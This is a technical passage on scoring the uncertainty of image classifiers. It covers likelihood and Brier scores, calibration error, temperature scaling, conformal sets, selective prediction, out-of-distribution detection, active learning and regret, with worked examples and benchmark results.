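Closeness to the posterior does not show which method predicts best, so users score the predicted probabilities against the labels of images kept out of training. Accuracy is too coarse because it only checks which class has the largest probability. A wrong prediction lowers accuracy by the same amount whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, but the 0.99 is far more misleading. The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score measure the overall quality of the probabilities, while expected calibration error measures only whether confidence matches accuracy.

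### Negative log-likelihood and Brier score

For $n$ test images, let $p_{ic}$ be the predicted probability of class $c$ for image $i$, and let $y_i$ be the correct class. The two scores are

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}\big(p_{ic} - \mathbf{1}[c = y_i]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c = y_i]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. The table gives their values for one image in a two-class problem.

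| Probability of the correct class | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.180 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 2.996 | 1.805 |
| 0.0001 | 9.210 | 2.000 |

The Brier score never exceeds 2, but the NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average NLL. If a method gives the correct class a probability of zero even once, the average is infinite.

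Papers do not always report Brier scores on the same scale. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) divides the sum by the number of classes, which makes every CIFAR-10 score a tenth of what the formula above gives.

### Proper scores

A useful score should reward honest probabilities. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier introduced his score in 1950 to find one that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. If $S(P, Q)$ is the average penalty for predicting $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$, a score is proper if

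$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

A score is proper if no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Both the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are strictly proper.

Some natural alternatives fail this test. Suppose 70% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas, and a classifier gives each one a probability $p$ of being a melanoma. If the penalty were the absolute gap between $p$ and the outcome, its average would be $0.7(1 - p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$. This is lowest at $p = 1$, so a classifier would score best by being wrongly certain. The average NLL is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes the error rate as proper but not strictly proper. In this example, every $p$ above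 0.5 gives the same error rate.

All strictly proper scores rank the true probabilities best, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect predictions differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on every image, while network B gives it 0.99 on 19 images out of 20 and 0.0001 on the other. A has the better NLL (0.357 against 0.470), but B has the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.180). The NLL is more relevant if confident errors are especially dangerous.

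*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. For image classifiers, the choice between the logarithmic score and the Brier score often matters little. Ashukha and colleagues found that the NLL and the Brier score were strongly correlated across many methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. The NLL also correlated closely with accuracy, so a better likelihood may come mostly from fewer errors.

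### Expected calibration error

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made this a common test for deep networks. They sort predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, usually 15, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

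$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. A reliability diagram plots the same accuracies against confidence, and a calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It assigns 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those are correct. It assigns the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 28 of those are correct.

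| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE of 0.08 does not show that the network is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also report a signed ECE, which omits the absolute value. Here it is −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04, and the minus sign means the network is overconfident overall.

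The signed calibration error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, here 0.79 − 0.83 = −0.04, regardless of how the predictions are binned. Because opposite errors cancel, it can be zero for a badly calibrated network. Seligmann and colleagues found that cancellation was rarely a problem in their experiments, because most models were either overconfident on nearly all predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them. They still report both the signed and unsigned versions.

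The sign is especially useful for ensembles. The largest probability in an averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' largest probabilities, so averaging tends to lower confidence. This helps if the members are overconfident, but can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites conflicting evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members, which this effect may help explain.

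### Effects of the bins and the test set size

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If one bin covers every confidence above 0.5, all 100 predictions fall into it and the ECE is 0.04 instead of 0.08. Narrower bins can raise the ECE. Suppose the 60 confident predictions consist of 30 at 0.92, with 29 right, and 30 at 0.98, with 22 right. With a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the ECE is still 0.08. Splitting this bin at 0.95 raises it to 0.108, because the first group is underconfident, the second is overconfident, and their errors no longer cancel.

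Very narrow bins cause a different problem because each holds few predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisy. ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, and they raise the score. A perfectly calibrated network that made 60 predictions with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65 would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, by chance alone. With 10,000 predictions in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.004.

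Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that this upward bias is most sensitive to test set size when the network is well calibrated. A small test set can therefore hide the difference between a good method and a mediocre one. They suggest measuring the benefit of recalibration by the change in a proper score, which needs no bins. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proves for two-class problems that the ECE approaches the true calibration error as the number of samples, and then the number of bins, increases, but medical test sets are often too small for this result to be relied on.

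The ECE also measures calibration only for the class with the highest probability. Gruber and Buettner note that a small probability of an aggressive cancer can justify action even if another diagnosis is more likely. They prove that the ECE can be zero while the full set of class probabilities is far from calibrated. Ashukha and colleagues tested a variant that covers all classes and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The variant's ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and the threshold below which it excludes probabilities.

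### Calibrated predictions that carry no information

The ECE is not a proper score, because a model can have a perfect ECE without using the input. Suppose that 10% of scans show a disease, and a model gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. The model always predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but the model cannot help a doctor decide which patients to examine. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same argument about any classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies.

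A proper score penalises this. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) splits the expected value of a strictly proper loss into a calibration part and a remainder, which is smaller when the predictions separate likely from unlikely outcomes. The split is easy to compute for the 100 predictions above if the outcome is whether the network was right, and the score is the squared gap between confidence and that outcome:

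$$\text{average squared gap} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\Big[\big(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big)^2 + \text{acc}_m\big(1 - \text{acc}_m\big)\Big]$$

| Stated confidence | ECE | Calibration part | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60, 0.65 for 40 | 0.08 | 0.0070 | 0.1605 | 0.1675 |
| 0.79 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.1659 |
| 0.85 for 60, 0.70 for 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.1605 | 0.1605 |

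Predicting 0.79 for every case and predicting the two correct frequencies both give an ECE of zero, but the two frequencies give a lower total because they separate the safer predictions from the riskier ones.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show how misleading this can be on ImageNet. They measured a widely downloaded image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that accuracy as its confidence for every prediction on the other 40,000. They split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes.

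| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Same value for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Constant confidence has by far the best ECE and the worst NLL and Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers report only accuracy and measures like the ECE, on which this useless method would rank best. They recommend always reporting the NLL or Brier score as well.

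Even the NLL and Brier score evaluate only the averaged prediction, so they cannot test whether the disagreement among networks is meaningful. Hoarau proposes a stricter condition, epistemic calibration, which requires the variance of the networks' predictions to equal their average squared distance from the true frequency. Suppose half the networks give a lesion a melanoma probability of 0.95 and half give 0.45, so the variance is 0.0625. If 70% of lesions with these predictions were melanomas, the average squared distance would also be 0.0625, and the condition would hold. If only 50% were, the distance would be 0.1025, and the method would understate its epistemic uncertainty.

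### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, as described earlier, divides every logit $z_c$ by one positive constant $T$:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c / T)}{\sum_{k} \exp(z_k / T)}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out images, without retraining the network. This temperature changes the predicted probabilities and is distinct from the temperature of a cold posterior, which changes the distribution over weights. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which a temperature of 2 changes to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For a model average, the logarithms of the averaged probabilities can serve as logits.

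Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet from 6.3% to 2.0%. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a whole matrix, overfitted the 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images and increased the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

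One number probably works so well because these networks are overconfident in a fairly uniform way. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse.

A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of errors. If the 100 predictions in the example involve two classes, lowering 0.95 to the correct 0.85 requires a temperature of about 1.7. This also lowers 0.65 to 0.59, although those predictions were right 70% of the time. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, so the temperature may be wrong when they don't.

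### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparisons of likelihood are fair only if every method uses its best temperature. Otherwise, a Bayesian method may appear better only because its average confidence is closer to its accuracy, which temperature scaling could also achieve for a single network. They call the log-likelihood at the best temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. To estimate it without reserving training data, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half and use it to score the other. They repeat this five times and average the results.

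This correction changed their conclusions. Before scaling, a single ordinary network had a worse likelihood on CIFAR-10 than Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and a KFAC Laplace approximation. After scaling, it came close to all three on every architecture except one. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved to first place on two architectures.

Temperature scaling could also reveal an improvement. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of an ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of the test image. This made the ensemble more accurate but worsened its likelihood before scaling, because the extreme crops left its confidence miscalibrated. After scaling, using the altered copies lowered the NLL of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739.

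*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise uses temperature scaling to remove a confounder that can hide calibration trends between models. However, the calibrated likelihood scores a method together with its recalibration step, so someone who has no labelled images to spare for fitting a temperature also needs the uncalibrated score.

Ashukha and colleagues warn against two other ways of comparing networks. The first measures how well uncertainty separates a network's correct answers from its errors. Each network makes different errors, so a weak network with many obvious errors can score higher than a strong one whose few errors are hard to spot. The second compares accuracy on predictions above a fixed confidence, such as 0.9. Two networks may keep very different numbers of images at that threshold, so the researchers suggest rejecting the same number from each,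 which also suits selective prediction.

### Regression: interval coverage and CRPS

When the target is a number, the model predicts a distribution over possible values, from which users can derive intervals. Interval coverage is the proportion of observed values that fall inside their predicted intervals. For example, if an ensemble predicts a Gaussian with mean 12 and variance 5, the 90% interval runs from 8.3 to 15.7. About 90% of such intervals should contain the observed value.

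Seligmann and colleagues turn this into a calibration error by averaging the gap between observed and intended coverage over several levels. If the 90% intervals contain 80% of the values and the 50% intervals contain 45%, the error is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075. The signed version is −0.075, which means the intervals are too narrow. Coverage has the same weakness as the ECE, because a model can match the intended coverage by giving every input the same wide interval.

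The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a strictly proper alternative. If $F(x)$ is the predicted probability that the value is at most $x$, and the observed value is $y$, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[y \le x]\big)^2 dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the prediction. The first term is the average distance from the observed value, and the second is a correction for the prediction's spread. Lower is better, and the units are those of the target. For a single predicted number, the CRPS is just the absolute error. If a model gives 10 and 14 equal probability and the value turns out to be 15, the CRPS is 3 − 1 = 2, compared with 3 for a single prediction of 12.

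*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* criticises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for favouring outcomes near the median of the prediction even if the model gave them little probability. In one example, the model scores 1 whether the outcome is 10 or 12, although it gave 12 no probability. The logarithmic score would give the model an infinite penalty for an outcome of 12.

### Split conformal prediction

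Split conformal prediction builds sets of labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate, even if the network's probabilities are poor. The user sets aside $n$ labelled images that were not used in training and gives each a score, such as one minus the predicted probability of its correct class. The scores are sorted in increasing order, and for a target of 90% the cutoff is the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 images this is the 90th score. If it equals 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. This set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the calibration and test images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Images from a new hospital or camera can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all images and calibration sets, so coverage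 may be lower for a rare disease or a particular group of patients. The sets meet the target even with a poor network, but they may be too large to be useful.

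## Scoring uncertainty by the decisions it supports

Likelihood and calibration scores measure the quality of predicted probabilities, but many users need uncertainty to decide which predictions to accept, which images to treat as unlike the training data, or which examples to pay an expert to label. Each decision depends on how an uncertainty score ranks the cases. The best ranking differs between decisions, so a method that works well for one can work badly for another.

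### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, the network answers the cases on which it is most confident and passes on the rest, as when a clinic refers doubtful retinal scans to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If $g(x_i)$ is the confidence on case $i$, $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

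$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

Suppose a classifier labels ten lesions, gets seven right, and answers them in order of confidence.

| Coverage | Confidence of the case added | Prediction | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
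| 10% | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.92 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.90 | right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 60% | 0.85 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
| 70% | 0.80 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 80% | 0.70 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.65 | right | 2 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 0.55 | wrong | 3 | 0.300 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk–coverage curve. A clinic that can refer three cases in ten needs only the 70% row, where referral removes two of the three errors and leaves a risk of 14%. To compare methods across all thresholds, researchers use the area under the curve (AURC), which here is the average of the last column, 0.153. The same classifier would score 0.065 if its three errors came last, and 0.30 on average if the cases were in random order. Rescaling the area so that 0 is the score for the best possible order and 1 is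 the average for a random order gives a normalised score of 0.38.

The AURC depends heavily on the most confident errors. An error on the first of ten cases raises the selective risk at every coverage and adds 0.293 to the area, 29 times as much as an error on the last case. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the errors by the number of all cases, not just those answered. The ratio then falls to ten to one, and the new area, the AUGRC, depends only on the accuracy $a$ and on how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions:

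$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The failure AUROC, $\text{AUROC}_f$, is the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. In the example, this holds for 16 of the 21 correct-wrong pairs, so $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.76 and the AUGRC is 0.095.

The choice between AURC and AUGRC can change which method looks best. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with an option to abstain was more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout, and its confidence scores better separated its errors from its correct predictions, yet Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC. Traub and colleagues traced this to a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

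### Calibration and ranking

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A constant confidence of 0.7 for all ten lesions would again give an ECE of zero, but a failure AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. If the classifier instead gave the seven correct predictions 0.99 and the three errors 0.98, its ranking would be perfect, but its ECE would be about 0.29 with all ten in one bin. Recalibration can lower the second classifier's ECE but can't improve the first's ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that a correction that keeps the confidences in the same order leaves selective prediction unchanged.

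Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of images by confidence when there are two classes, but not always when there are more. For example, an image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits of 2.2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.90. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.69 and 0.75, so the second image ranks higher. In practice, the effect on ranking is small. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that temperature scaling and last-layer Laplace greatly reduced the ECE on ImageNet but separated right from wrong predictions no better than an ordinary network.

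A poor risk–coverage curve can have causes other than the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) divides the shortfall from a perfect ordering into the parts due to label noise, the limits of the model, ranking error, finite sample size, and implementation or distribution shift. Label noise and a limited model can produce a large shortfall by themselves.

### Out-of-distribution detection

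Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether uncertainty separates foreign images from in-domain ones. Researchers compute an uncertainty score for each image and report the AUROC, the probability that a random foreign image scores higher than a random in-domain one. If three in-domain images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and two foreign ones score 0.3 and 0.6, the foreign image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Some papers also report the share of in-domain images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the foreign ones.

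The best possible score for this task is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

which compares how probable the image is in the foreign source and in the training source. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more foreign images. The ratio involves neither the labels nor the network's predictions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the related point that the evaluation depends only on the task and the training set. A detector therefore loses marks for flagging an in-domain image even if the network gets that image wrong.

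Most out-of-distribution detectors use the outputs or internal features of a classifier trained only on in-domain data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), they measure whether the features are unusual or the prediction is unconfident, not whether the image comes from another source. They can therefore give a high score to an ambiguous in-domain photograph and a low score to an image from another source that has familiar features.

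### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses uncertainty to decide which examples to label next. The user trains a network on a small labelled set, scores a pool of unlabelled examples, gets labels for the highest-scoring ones, retrains the network and repeats. Benchmarks usually average the test accuracy over all rounds, which favours scores that improve accuracy while few examples are labelled.

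When choosing one example to label, the ideal choice is the one that would most reduce the retrained network's error over the test distribution. Finding it would require retraining the network for every candidate and every possible label, so users rely on the current network's uncertainty instead. If the aim is to learn as much as possible about the weights from one label, the best choice is the example with the highest mutual information, the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition. Selecting a batch by this score can still work poorly, because the highest-scoring images may be nearly identical.

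### Regret

None of these tasks measures epistemic uncertainty directly. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure it through regret, the expected error beyond that of the best possible predictor. If $p$ holds the true class probabilities for an image and $q$ the predicted ones, the expected logarithmic loss, or risk, splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_c p_c \log q_c}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{regret}}$$

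Suppose an image has a true probability of 0.9 of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog, and the network assigns cat a probability of 0.55. The risk, measured as expected log loss, is 0.618 nats. A perfect predictor would have a risk of 0.325, so the network's regret is 0.293. If only the predicted class matters, the regret is zero, because cat is the best answer either way. For exact Bayesian inference, mutual information equals the expected log-loss regret under the posterior, so regret is a natural target for the uncertainty estimate.

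Computing regret requires the true class probabilities, which one label per image cannot provide. Paplhám and colleagues therefore substituted the votes of many people on each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Eight datasets from the DCIC collection have several labels per image and cover subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces with several guesses at each person's age.

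They tested fourteen methods, plus one more on DCIC. For each, they removed the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first and tracked the average regret of those that remained. As with the AURC, they normalised the area under this regret–coverage curve so that it reflects the order of the images more than the quality of the predictions. They then tested the same networks on selective prediction and OOD detection, and retrained networks for active learning. On CIFAR-10, active learning began with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds.

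### How the rankings compare

The table gives the correlation between the methods' rankings on two tasks, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Where there are two numbers, the first is for near OOD images, which resemble the training data, and the second is for far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets include handwritten digits and textures. For DCIC, all the OOD images are far and come from the other DCIC datasets.

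| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and OOD detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, how well a method detects foreign images barely predicts how well it identifies regret. The correlation between the two is 0.18, and it falls to −0.03 without the one method that came last on both tasks. Random variation between training runs does not explain the weak correlation, because regret rankings from two random seeds correlated at 0.93.

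The next table shows the ranks of eight of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses a single network and measures how unusual an image's features are. Evidential networks output a distribution over the class probabilities. The last column ranks the methods by unnormalised regret area, which also depends on how good the predictions are.

| Method | Near OOD | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret | Regret, not normalised |
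|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean-field variational | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A deep ensemble ranked first for near OOD detection and active learning but eighth at ordering images by regret. SWAG ranked second at that ordering but eleventh at near OOD detection. The evidential network ranked first by normalised regret but last before normalisation, because it ordered its regrets well but they were large. The area before normalisation is therefore more useful for choosing a method to use, because it measures the regret that remains in the accepted predictions. The deep ensemble rises to third by that measure.

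Rankings on OOD detection and regret could differ just as much on real-world images. Across the eight DCIC datasets, DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but ranked fourteenth of fifteen methods on regret. Its normalised regret area was 0.949, hardly better than that of a random order.

### Why the tasks favour different methods

The tasks disagree because a different score is optimal for each:

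| Task | Quantity that the best score orders by |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Risk of the current network on the image |
| Regret | The part of that risk that a perfect predictor would avoid |
| OOD detection | Probability of the image in the foreign source relative to the training source |
| Active learning, one label | Fall in the retrained network's error over all images |

Paplhám and colleagues demonstrate this on a curve similar to the one in Jiménez and colleagues' earlier example, with one region that oscillates fast, one with few training points and one with heavy noise. Every optimal score has an exact formula here, so estimation error doesn't affect the results. They used each score to select the worst 20% of inputs. The selective prediction score mostly selected inputs in the noisy region, the regret score selected those where the fitted curve was wrong, and the OOD detection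 score selected those in the region with few training points. They measured the overlap between two scores as the number of inputs selected by both, divided by the number selected by at least one. It was 0.26 for selective prediction and regret, and at most 0.35 for any pair.

Active learning gives the clearest evidence that the tasks have different aims. On DCIC, the researchers could compute the true regret of every unlabelled image and use it to choose what to label. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of regret, would lead to the same choices. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, led to higher accuracy than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. When each training image had one label, choosing by true regret was worse than choosing at random on six of seven datasets. An image with large regret can be so unusual that its label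 improves few other predictions. True regret did beat random choice on APPA-REAL.

Another comparison on CIFAR-10 used 31 active-learning runs that differed only in how they chose images. Runs with higher accuracy tended to produce networks with lower average regret (correlation 0.76), but accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well the networks' uncertainty ranked their regret (0.17). A good active-learning result is therefore weak evidence that a method identifies its own avoidable errors.

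### When risk and regret differ

Selective prediction and regret ranked the methods similarly because of the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69% of the risk, and ordering the images by risk or by regret gave almost the same result (a correlation of 0.99). The two tasks' rankings differ more when most of the risk is noise that no predictor could avoid. Training the DCIC networks on the full spread of votes brought them closer to this situation and lowered the median correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs, the correlation between the two method rankings was only 0.25.

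Selective prediction and the regret task can prioritize different images for rejection. For example, suppose people split evenly between cat and dog on one image, and the network predicts 0.5 for each. The risk is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. Everyone calls a second image a cat, but the network gives cat a probability of only 0.55, so the risk and the regret are both 0.60 nats. Selective prediction rejects the first image first, while the regret task rejects the second first. If rejected images go to a person, referring the second is more useful, because another person would be equally likely to call the first a cat or a dog.

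Some users may want to limit both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule then rejects images with a high value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda\,E, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1$$

where $A$ is the true aleatoric part of the risk and $E$ is the regret. Setting $\lambda = 1/2$ gives selective prediction and $\lambda = 1$ gives the regret task. In the example, the order of the two images switches at about $\lambda = 0.54$.

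### Limits of the regret test

The votes are an imperfect substitute for true probabilities. A mistake that most labellers share counts as the truth, and the DCIC datasets have few votes per image. Regret also includes error from a network that is too small or poorly trained, so more data would not remove all of it. More data did remove much of it on CIFAR-10, where average regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

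The study used one architecture per dataset and three random seeds, or five on APPA-REAL. On three DCIC datasets, regret rankings did not agree reliably across seeds, so the researchers left those datasets out of the medians. With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 cannot be distinguished from zero, and a true correlation somewhat above 0.18 remains possible. The regret rankings also depend on the loss, since those under the logarithmic loss and the Brier score correlated at only 0.42 on CIFAR-10H. Most users cannot run this test on their own data unless they collect repeated labels.

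### Correlated estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty

Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace and SWAG. The two estimates ranked images similarly. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the entropy decomposition fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

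Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can also be correlated, for example when a network errs mostly on ambiguous images. The correlation between the true aleatoric part and the regret was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on DCIC. A deep ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.77 on CIFAR-10H, lower than the true correlation, so a high correlation on that dataset is not a sign of failure.

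The reply is weaker for ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated it and estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45, well below 0.78. However, they calculated this limit from disagreement among human labellers and the networks' own epistemic estimates, and errors in those estimates could make the limit too low.

A more direct test is whether two estimates improve decisions. This is only possible where risk and regret differ, as they do on Treeversity#6 and on Pig, another DCIC dataset. Paplhám and colleagues scored how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret, with 0 for the optimum and 1 for a random order. The best weighted combination of a method's two estimates typically scored 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6, only 4% and 9% better than the best single estimate. There is little sign so far that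 the decomposition helps, although the high correlations do not prove that it fails.

### Specialised methods

Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks and found that none was best on all of them. The best out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on ImageNet was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on in-domain images. It had also been tuned on corrupted images of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. Evidential methods were the best at detecting their own errors but were less accurate, so they were no longer the best when methods were scored on accuracy across all coverages. Most other methods performed close to an ordinary network at both OOD detection and error detection.

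Results also depend on how several predictions are reduced to one uncertainty score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, represented the same networks' predictions both as a set of equally weighted predictions and as a range of probabilities for each class. Which representation did better depended on the formula used to measure uncertainty, and the differences were clearer in OOD detection than in selective prediction. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, propose a single score that adds a prediction's distance from the correct label to a penalty for vagueness. The user still has to decide how heavily to penalize vagueness.

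The results also depended on the dataset. In Mucsányi and colleagues' experiments, the rankings of the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen tasks. As the images were corrupted more severely, uncertainty estimates on ImageNet still separated right from wrong predictions almost as well as on clean images, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, this separation worsened as accuracy fell.

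## What CIFAR and ImageNet tests found

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to tests on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of this kind. Later studies added more methods, newer architectures and large pretrained models. Ensembles still lead in most of these studies, but their lead is smaller and depends more on the setting than the 2019 results suggested.

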